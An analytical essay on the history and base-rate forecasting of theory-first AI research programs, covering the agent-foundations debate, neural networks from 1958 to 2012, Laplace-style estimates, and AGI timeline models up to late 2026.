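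The steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and in the 1760s James Watt made a much more efficient one. Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of such engines until 1824. He showed that the best possible efficiency depends only on the hot and cold temperatures. We now write this limit as $1 - T_{cold}/T_{hot}$, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and cooling water at 20°C, the limit is about 21 percent, while Newcomen's engines achieved less than 1 percent.

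Newcomen's steam engine worked by letting air pressure push a piston into a partial vacuum. Scientists had studied air pressure and vacuums in the previous century, although historians disagree about how much of this science Newcomen knew. But builders improved steam engines for more than a hundred years without knowing what limited them. Carnot's theory eventually helped engineers design better engines, but they did not need it to build useful ones. Language models have so far developed much as steam engines did before Carnot.

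### The argument over agent foundations

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair defended research that uses mathematics to understand what agents are. Altair found it hard to think of experiments that would help at this stage, and compared the work to the theory of computation, much of which predates electronic computers.

An anonymous critic replied that people can invent endless elegant models, and only contact with reality can show which ones apply. In the critic's view, attempts at difficult science without such feedback "almost universally fail". We remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The critic also argued that researchers can already test a theory of agency on humans and current AI models.

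Another commenter, aysja, objected to this account of history, arguing that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines all came largely from reasoning about principles. Aysja added that experiments also suffer from selection, because people forget most of those too. The critic answered that experiments are for discarding failed ideas, and that the theories on the list succeeded because scientists later tested them.

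The critic is right about selection, because a list of famous theories cannot show how often theories succeed, any more than TRACES can. But the same objection weakens the claim that nearly all theories fail, because nobody in the exchange counted the failures either. Most experiments fail too, but researchers usually learn something from a failed experiment within days or months, while an untested theory can stay wrong for decades.

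The examples are also less similar to agent foundations than they first appear. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which messages can get through with almost no errors. If a line flips 11 percent of its bits at random, the limit is about half a bit of message for every bit sent. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, and knew the practical problem well. Even so, engineers took until 1993 to find practical codes that came close to the limit.

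Altair suggested that Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted he or she was unsure. If the commenters are right, Turing is a weaker example of a researcher solving a practical problem without experiments, though a stronger example of mathematics that turned out to be unexpectedly useful.

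Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, pointed out that a theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or might belong with the study of complex systems, where researchers often have to observe and simulate, so the reference class problem arises again. Expert opinion doesn't settle this problem. The critic quoted a warning by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, against treating intelligence like physics, but Ngo replied that he had changed his mind and was now close to the view he had criticised.

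Altair also said that the work was eventually meant to produce testable predictions about real systems, but had not yet done so after more than three years. Cole Wyeth, a mathematician, had predicted from related theory that language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction without special training. He said that experiments apparently supported this, though he called the connection "very loose".

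The best argument for theory was aysja's point that a base rate leaves out the value of the successes. Suppose a theory project costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing something worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected value is $10,000 and the project is not worth funding. The argument therefore depends on the success rate, which cannot be determined from the famous examples.

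Who pays also matters. A government or charity can fund many theories and be satisfied if the world gains from one of them, but an investor in a single company cannot.

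## Causes of failure, and whether successful programs shared them

Six causes recur in the histories of the programs that fell short:

1. The theory left the hardest step for later. For Cyc, that step was learning by reading.
2. No computer could carry out the ideal method, as with AIXI.
3. Small demonstrations did not grow. Vicarious never got from distorted letters to language.
4. No outside test could show that the program was wrong, as with the Human Brain Project's simulated tissue.
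5. Cheaper general means overtook special hardware or hand labour, as with the Fifth Generation's logic machines.
6. Secrecy or loyalty to one founder made correction harder, as at Cycorp and MIRI.

| Program | Hard step left for later | Ideal not computable | Demonstrations did not grow | No outside test | Overtaken by general means | Secrecy or founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
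| Fifth Generation | partly | – | partly | partly | yes | – |
| Human Brain Project | yes | – | yes | yes | – | partly |
| Numenta's HTM | yes | – | yes | partly | – | – |
| Vicarious | yes | – | yes | – | partly | – |
| AIXI | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| OpenCog | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| MIRI | yes | partly | – | yes | – | yes |

"Yes" means that builders, evaluators or published results document the problem. A dash means only that the case history shows no sign of it.

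"Partly" covers the mixed cases. The Fifth Generation's parallel machines were faster, but programmers using its final language had to work out the method themselves, and outsiders could not easily run its software. Numenta published a benchmark, but it had designed the benchmark itself. The Human Brain Project's board replaced Markram's committee, but only after a public revolt. Vicarious's visual model relied on neither special hardware nor hand labour, but large networks overtook it. MIRI's logical induction can run in principle but is far too slow to use.

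The third column is almost another way of describing failure, since a program whose demonstrations kept growing would have succeeded. People in the field already knew the pattern. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites a 1982 *Fortune* article warning against the "first-step fallacy", or mistaking a simple program that works for the beginnings of a truly intelligent one.

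The other columns may also be misleading, because successes can share the features of failures. Successful companies, for example, often have overworked founders, as failed ones do. To find out whether these features cause failure, we need to check whether the approach that worked had them too.

### Neural networks from 1958 to 2012

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press in Washington. A computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell whether squares were on the left or right of a field, with 97 correct answers in 100 trials (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech into another language would take only one more step, though a difficult one.

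The demonstration showed less than it seemed to. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it did not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size in random positions. Rosenblatt admitted this in his technical papers and complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

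The hardest step was to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections. A single perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on:

- With neither input on, the total is 0, so $t$ must be at least 0.
- Each input must be enough by itself, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$.
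- With both on, the total is $w_1 + w_2$, which is more than $2t$ and therefore more than $t$. The perceptron switches on when it should stay off.

A single-layer network can't solve this problem with any weights, but a two-layer network can. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Such a network is hard to train. When the answer is wrong, the training procedure has to find which inner connection to change. Because the units are either on or off, a slight change to one connection usually leaves the answer the same, so it doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction. A researcher quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* calls this the main reason neural networks fell out of favour.

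By the mid-1960s the main American groups were in trouble. A team at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University successfully applied its learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt continued work on Tobermory, a room-sized perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but could not get funding for a large project.

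Olazaran shows that the crisis in neural network research was well under way by 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for it. However, the two had been making similar arguments for years before the book, which proved limits on what single-layer networks can do. Papert later acknowledged that competition for funding was part of their motive. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He was right, but nobody could yet show it. Believers in symbolic AI "mocked and ostracized" neural networks for a long time, according to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018).

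David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made a solution called backpropagation widely known in 1986. It uses units whose output changes smoothly, so a computer can work backwards from the error and calculate how much each connection contributed. For example, suppose slightly raising an inner unit's output cuts the error by 0.5 times as much, and slightly strengthening a connection raises that output by 0.2 times as much. Strengthening the connection then cuts the error by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 times the increase in strength. Training adjusts every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error.

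In the 1990s, neural networks read handwritten digits on bank cheques. But large ones were slow to train, and other learning methods often did as well on the small datasets of the time.

That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of the whole computer at perhaps $1,500. Within a decade, much larger networks were writing fluent text.

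### What a forecaster would have said in 1975 and 2005

A forecaster in 1975 would have found that all three main American groups had stopped or changed subject, and that none of the promises of 1958 had come true. Symbolic AI had not produced general intelligence either, but it had the money and most of the researchers. As in 1971, it was sensible to give any neural network program a very low chance of success. The forecaster would have wrongly given the symbolic programs a somewhat better chance.

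Claude Shannon did better in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He called simulating the brain's neurons an important line of research "with a long-range future", but expected no spectacular results for a decade or two, noting that the brain has billions of neurons while simulated networks had a few thousand at best. This inside-view forecast was more accurate than one based on the record of past projects would have been.

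By 2005 neural networks had led to useful products, so a forecaster could have expected more narrow successes. General intelligence would still have looked unlikely, because no research program of any kind had achieved it in half a century. Gwern recalls that even in 2010, everyone who really believed in deep learning could have fit in a moderate-sized conference room.

However, the cause of the earlier failures had partly gone away by 2005. Yuxi Liu, who also wrote the history of Cyc, writes in *The Perceptron Controversy* that the approach died in the 1960s because it could not scale, and revived in the 1980s when backpropagation allowed it to. Nobody in 1975 had a practical way to train several layers, whereas researchers in 2005 had the method and lacked only data and computing power, which were both growing fast.

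There was also some direct evidence that more data would help. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several simple programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". The programs were still improving at a billion words of text, and some that had done badly with little data overtook the others. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably have raised the estimate for neural networks, though probably not by enough.

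### The same six causes in the program that won

Neural networks had several of the features in the first table, but which ones changed over time:

| Cause | Perceptrons, 1969 | Neural networks, 2005 | GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard step left for later | yes | partly | partly |
| Ideal not computable | – | – | – |
| Demonstrations did not grow | yes | partly | – |
| No outside test | – | – | – |
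| Overtaken by general means | yes | – | – |
| Secrecy or founder | – | – | partly |

In the 1969 column, Rosenblatt's specially built machines count as overtaken by ordinary computers. In 2005, researchers could train networks with several layers but still struggled with very deep ones. GPT-3 is rated "partly" for the hard step because it could not carry out long tasks or keep learning from experience. It is also rated "partly" for secrecy because OpenAI published a detailed paper but kept the model private. OpenAI later disclosed much less about GPT-4.

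Perceptrons had three of the six problems in 1969, the same number as AIXI and OpenCog. Anyone using the list then would have rejected the approach that later succeeded. Leaving the hardest step for later is a poor warning sign on its own, because the perceptron's supporters did that and other people found the missing method. Secrecy doesn't distinguish the failed programs from the successful ones either.

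The lack of an outside test is the most useful of the six causes for forecasting, because a forecaster can check for it on a venture's first day. It fully applies to four of the eight programs that fell short and partly to two more. It never applied to neural networks, since anyone could count how many digits or photographs a network got wrong. But a good test does not guarantee success. AIXI's approximation and Vicarious had one and still fell short, and the comparison with neural networks rests on a single line of research.

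### Was the belief in scale a theory?

Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, said that researchers already had the right ideas and that, once they had data and compute, the last thing missing was "conviction". That sounds much like what the founder of a theory-first program would say.

Gwern wrote the best-known statement of the strong scaling hypothesis in 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared, and called the hypothesis "a radical theory". It holds that once researchers have a design that can be scaled up, such as the transformer, they need only train larger and larger versions on varied data, and that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks. Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind before scaling it up.

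For language, the argument is that predicting text perfectly would require understanding. A program with no information about the language needs 8 bits to store each character. Using letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, and using spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences the program generates begin to make sense. Gwern estimates that people need about 0.7. To close that gap, a program has to predict, for example, that ice cream in a freezer will stay frozen and that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead.

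Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument for the scaling hypothesis logically sound but unconvincing, because AIXI is also intelligent in theory but useless in practice. A model might have needed more text than exists, or an impossibly large computer, to learn the subtler facts. As a theory, then, the scaling hypothesis had much the same weakness as the theories that failed.

Three things separated it from them. The gains came early and were easy to measure. The tests were cheap, since a small model could show in days whether a change helped. And the results followed a curve. In the version OpenAI published with GPT-3, the average prediction error is

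$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is the compute used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (a million billion calculations per second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would reduce the error to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts it by about a tenth, so a laboratory that trained a model ten times larger and saw no such improvement would know that something was wrong. Lenat's forecasts about Cyc gave no comparable warning, because he could always move the number of facts it needed.

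The curve predicts a model's error, though, not which abilities it will gain. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The models of 2026 have proved that wrong, but the curve could not have shown this in advance.

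Gwern's list of early believers includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It contains only people who turned out to be right. Supporters of other ideas were just as convinced, so conviction is weak evidence of who will succeed.

We would call the scaling hypothesis a theory of intelligence, but a thin one, because it requires a general learning method, varied data and a lot of compute, and leaves almost everything else to training. OpenAI still does not count as a theory-first program. It had tried other methods first, so the belief influenced how much it spent more than what it built. It also never had to decide whether to keep the theory after poor results, because the results stayed good. Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up two years later, that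 the scaling curves still had not bent. Sutskever has since shown some willingness to move on. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying it was time to return to research, "just with big computers".

Rosenblatt's own program looks much more theory-first. He based its design on an account of the brain and kept to it until he died. The approach that won therefore began with a theory, but it succeeded after other people had changed the units, the training method and the hardware.

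### How reliable were founders' predictions?

AI's founders made poor forecasts, though some of the most famous examples are unfair to them. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also described jobs people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

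The statistician I. J. Good is a fairer example because he published several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, until around 1979. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994. His date moved fifteen years later over those eleven years, though the two targets differ somewhat.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent, who came closest, expected them to take more than 50 years.

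*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 by experts, 21 (34 percent) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts disagreed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

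The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because only forecasts with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012. Some of the later guesses of about twenty years now look accurate, but if people in a field keep predicting "twenty years", they will eventually be right even if they have no skill at forecasting.

Armstrong and Sotala attribute forecasters' poor record mainly to a lack of feedback. Experts forecast well when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had yet built a human-level machine. They also argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs a new insight. They criticise forecasters who simply worked out when computers would match the brain's power, because such forecasts often ignored whether anyone would know how to program those computers.

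That was a fair criticism, but these forecasts have held up better than most. In 1998 Moravec expected affordable computers to rival the human brain in the 2020s. He was extending a measurable trend, while most founders had only a plan. More recent experts have also underestimated progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, advances in language models surprised most of them in 2022 and 2023.

All these reviews depend on forecasts clear enough to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and Goertzel's "if we really, really try" is a good example. A founder's predicted date for general intelligence should therefore carry little weight. A prediction of next year's score on a public test is more useful, because an error will show up while there is still time to change the design.

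## Turning the record into a probability

None of the ten larger theory-first projects in the 2020 survey has produced general intelligence. Ten failures do not make an eleventh certain, so the next program's chance of success is above zero, even though the observed success rate is zero. Statisticians have several ways to estimate that chance from such a record.

### From no successes to a number

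The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the best-known correction, the rule of succession. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming, before seeing any results, that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. For no successes in ten attempts, it gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent.

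Harold Jeffreys, a British mathematician, started from a different assumption, that rates near 0 or 100 percent are more likely than rates in the middle. His version adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure:

$$\frac{s+0.5}{n+1}$$

Jeffreys's prior gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, for the same ten programs. It may suit theories of intelligence slightly better, since a theory that leaves out something essential will probably fail every time.

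Both formulas give a best guess. To find out how high the true rate could be, suppose that each program has the same chance $p$ of success. All $n$ programs then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If we rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a run of failures less than 5 percent likely, the highest value left is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten programs, this upper bound is 25.9 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials. In one example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate is now below 31 percent, but they can't conclude that the combination is harmless. Ten failed AI programs are similarly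 weak evidence that the theory-first approach never works.

### The class matters more than the formula

| Reference class | Successes | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten larger theory-first projects | 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, without the two unfinished ones | 0 of 8 | 10.0% | 5.6% | 31.2% |
| A wider class that includes small projects | 0 of 60 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
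| The ten larger projects plus neural networks | 1 of 11 | 15.4% | 12.5% | 36.4% |

The figure of 60 is illustrative. Nobody has sorted all 72 projects in the 2020 survey by approach, but a broad count of theory-first programs could plausibly reach 60.

When the record contains no successes, Laplace's estimate is always less than twice Jeffreys's. Changing the reference class moves Laplace's estimate from 1.6 to 15.4 percent, a factor of more than nine. A forecaster should therefore spend much more time choosing cases than choosing a formula.

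The last row needs care because the result depends on whether we count programs or traditions. Rosenblatt's perceptron program did not produce general intelligence, so if we count programs, adding it gives no successes in 11 and lowers Laplace's estimate to 7.7 percent. We get one success only if we treat all work on neural networks from 1958 to today as a single case, but then symbolic AI and brain simulation should each be a single case too. With one success among, say, five such traditions, Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 29 percent. This estimates a tradition's chance of success over many decades, so it is little help to a company with five years of funding.

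A less generous count, which treats DeepMind as a theory-first program that switched, again has one success in 11 and gives the same 15.4 percent. That figure suits a forecast made on the day a venture starts.

A badly chosen class can also have the answer built in. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from an online forecasting course, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 election after grouping him with candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". The three-question test has a milder form of this fault, because it drops programs that switch.

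### Starting from a lower guess

Laplace's rule usually overstates the chance of something that has never happened, because it starts at 1/2 before anyone has tried, when $n$ and $s$ are both zero. Tom Davidson, who studied the problem for Open Philanthropy, points out in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that in 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a new London office tower, a 50 percent chance of collapsing within a year. The overestimate shrinks only gradually as failures accumulate.

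Davidson's solution is to choose a more realistic chance for the first attempt. If that chance is $1/N$, and we keep one imaginary success, the estimate after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case $N=2$. If we give the first program a 1 in 50 chance, ten failures lower the chance for the next one to 1 in 60, or 1.7 percent, and sixty failures lower it to 1 in 110, or 0.9 percent. The choice between counting 10 and 60 programs now matters less, because the low estimate comes mostly from the starting guess. That guess reflects the common-sense view that most very ambitious research projects miss their main goal, and the record doesn't determine it.

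We will use 2 percent as a working estimate of the chance that one new theory-first venture achieves general success, though anything from about 1 to 8 percent is easy to defend. Seven of the eight finished projects were graded as narrow successes, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of narrow success at 8/10, or 80 percent. This is probably too high for a new company, because the survey's larger projects had already survived long enough to become large.

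### One venture or any venture

An investor wants to know whether a particular company will succeed. A government may care more about whether any company will. If 15 ventures each have a 2 percent chance, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

So it can be sensible to expect every individual venture to fail and still take seriously the possibility that one of them will succeed.

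Independence is doubtful, though. Founders borrow ideas from one another, train on similar hardware and compete with the same language models for staff and customers. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that any theory-first design can work with today's knowledge and computers. If one can, each venture has a 20 percent chance, and otherwise none has any. Each venture still has a 2 percent chance overall (0.1 × 0.2), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

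$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.8^{15}) \approx 9.6\%$$

This is much less than 26 percent because the ventures tend to succeed or fail together. In most possible futures no venture succeeds, and in a few futures several do.

Uncertainty about the success rate has a similar effect. After ten failures, Laplace's rule gives the next venture a 1/12 chance of success. Treating 15 ventures as independent at that rate gives a 73 percent chance of at least one success. But under the rule, the estimate falls with each failure, so the chance that all 15 fail is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 25/26 = 11/26, and the chance of at least one success is 58 percent. That is still implausibly high, because the rule's starting estimate is generous.

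### Budgets and unfinished work

Supporters of theory-led research can object that many of the old programs never had a fair chance. Counting Cyc and the poorly funded OpenCog as equal attempts makes the evidence against such research look stronger than it is. If the ten larger projects together had the resources for only four serious attempts, Laplace's rule would give 1/6, or 17 percent, and the upper bound would rise to 53 percent.

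The objection is fair, but the Human Brain Project, one of the best-funded attempts in the class, did no better. A small budget can be a result of failure as well as a cause, because a program with little to show usually loses its backers.

SingularityNET and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence could still succeed, but leaving out these unfinished projects raises Laplace's estimate only from 8.3 to 10 percent. A more serious problem is that an idea can outlast the program that introduced it, as the perceptron did. The 2 percent figure should therefore apply only to what a venture itself achieves, and people should judge separately whether its theory might eventually help others.

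### Is this only an analogy?

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has argued against using the outside view for anything as new as advanced AI. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he accepts that it works for homework. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Predicting when the next essay will be finished is like predicting the next ball drawn from a barrel after seeing many similar balls come out.

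Yudkowsky thinks that no such barrel exists for AI that improves itself. He describes how people chose different classes for it and reached opposite conclusions:

- One commenter compared belief in such an AI to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each had brought much faster growth, so Hanson expected an economy that would double every week or two.
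- Yudkowsky said that if forced to play this game, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that very little would go on as before.

In the comments, Yudkowsky added that people in such cases look for a reference class that supports what they already believe. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that allowed only vague predictions.

Hanson replied that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. An outside view uses fairly visible features of a case, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference about its internal workings. In his opinion, the useful question is how well grounded each description is, which people can examine by looking at its past performance. He also objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a lot of time answering Yudkowsky's arguments in detail.

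Yudkowsky's standard is that past cases should be about as similar to the new case as they are to each other. Theory-first ventures meet this standard better than self-improving AI does. A new brain-inspired company, for example, probably resembles Numenta more than Numenta resembles Cyc. But theory-first ventures are few, and they vary far more than homework assignments do. A base rate from such a small, varied class is a reasonable starting point, but good evidence about a particular design, such as steady gains on an independent test, should be able to change the forecast substantially.

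### Davidson's forecast for the whole field

Forecasters have also used these methods to estimate when anyone will build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what a person isolated since 1956 should expect if they learned each year only how much work and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2036. But it would also have given the Dartmouth researchers a 91 percent chance of success within ten years, so Davidson looked for a better starting guess in four reference classes:

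| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1 in 300, on a conservative estimate |
| Major technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

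Davidson considered the first class the most relevant and chose a starting annual probability of 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the probability falls to 1 in 364 for the next year, and the total probability of success by 2036 is about 4 percent.

He then counted attempts by effort instead of years. Treating each 1 percent increase in the total research ever done as an attempt raises the estimate to 8 percent, because a rapidly growing field makes many attempts each year. Using increases in the computing power of the largest AI systems gives 15 percent. Davidson combined several versions into a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, notes that the result depends very heavily on the choice of reference classes, just as it does for individual programs.

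Starting at 1 in 300 is equivalent to expecting a 25 percent chance of success within a century, and people can discuss whether that is reasonable without identifying a first trial. This weakens the objection of a reader commenting on another copy of the guide, who called the method useless because no clear event counts as the start of trying to build AGI.

According to Epoch AI, Davidson's model gave only about a 6 percent chance of AGI before 2030. His definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and cost no more. Even so, the AI systems of 2026 are much closer to meeting it than the forecast suggested. Davidson acknowledged that his model ignored evidence about how close researchers were to AGI. He thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI. Correcting for it would therefore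 have lowered those estimates and made the forecast worse.

A more detailed forecast from the same period also put AGI too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing AGI would need and when companies could afford it, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that most of the reasoning held up. But Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they actually improved by about 200 percent a year. With updated figures, a later version of the model points to 2030. The model's advantage over a base rate is that people could identify the wrong assumption and correct it.

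### How long until the next paradigm?

In May 2026 Alexander made a simpler argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that a new paradigm might come soon, in reply to people who think AGI must be far away because language models will never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. The transformer was nine years old, so the typical wait for an equally important advance would be another nine years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three.

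The 25 percent follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the wait between two paradigms. There is then a 25 percent chance that we are in the last quarter of it. If exactly three quarters of the wait has passed and that took nine years, the whole wait is twelve years and three remain. The general formula, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reached by a different route, gives the chance of seeing no success for another $t$ years after $T$ years without one:

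$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

With $T=9$ and $t=3$, this is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of success. Unlike Laplace's original rule, the formula gives the same answer whether we count in years or in months.

#### Testing the rule on past paradigms

Alexander's list of the main advances that led to current models includes the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would also have given a 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within three years. The next advance on the list came 34 years later. The rule gave a 21 percent chance of waiting at least that long, so this one case does not refute it.

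A fuller test would apply the rule at every moment between 1967 and 2010. Its 25 percent forecast would have come true only if made in the last quarter of that period, from about 1999, so it would have been right 25 percent of the time. The same is true for a completed wait of any length, so passing this test is no evidence that the rule reflects anything about AI research.

The answer also depends on which advances we count. If we count only those as important as deep learning, the last one came 16 years ago, and the chance of another reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. If we also count step-by-step reasoning, it reaches 25 percent in eight months. Adding the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986, which Alexander leaves out, would split the 43-year gap roughly in half.

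Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula works badly if there are good reasons to expect a long wait and people have been watching for only a short time. Nine years is short for a scientific field. Alexander thinks the rule, if anything, overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. But he also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving, which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

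Yudkowsky would probably distrust any such date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will arrive but almost never when. Some people still thought the first aeroplane flight and the first nuclear weapon were 50 years away when each was only two years away. Alexander's 25 percent is easier to defend if we read it as a statement of ignorance. It mainly shows that AGI may not be remote even if it needs a new paradigm.

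#### What it means for theory-first ventures

A new paradigm does not have to come from a theory-first venture, and the transformer did not. If one new paradigm in ten came from such a venture, Alexander's 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within three years would imply a 2.5 percent chance of one from all these ventures combined. Divided equally among 15 ventures, that is less than 0.2 percent each.

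Alexander expects any leading laboratory that adopted the new paradigm to supply enormous computing power quickly, since the data centres already exist. A venture that found the paradigm could therefore be graded "contributed part", while a larger company used it to build general intelligence.

### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that future research will resemble past research. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems do some of the research. In early 2026 Alexander wrote that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects. By the end of the year the evidence of such effects was stronger, though mixed.

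OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text before further training. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, and about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader of the laboratory, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

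Automated research could help theory-first ventures by reducing the money lost on each failed design. Suppose each design has a 2 percent chance of success, and a company that could afford to test only one can now test ten by using automated researchers. If the designs are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A company that tried ten variations on one mistaken theory would gain far less.

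The company would also need to recognise which ideas deserve a large test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that AI agents' best methods for reducing ten measurable faults in small models beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI did less well when Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in *TASTE* (August 2026). The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. AI therefore seems most useful where a score quickly shows whether an idea works, and many theories of intelligence have lacked one.

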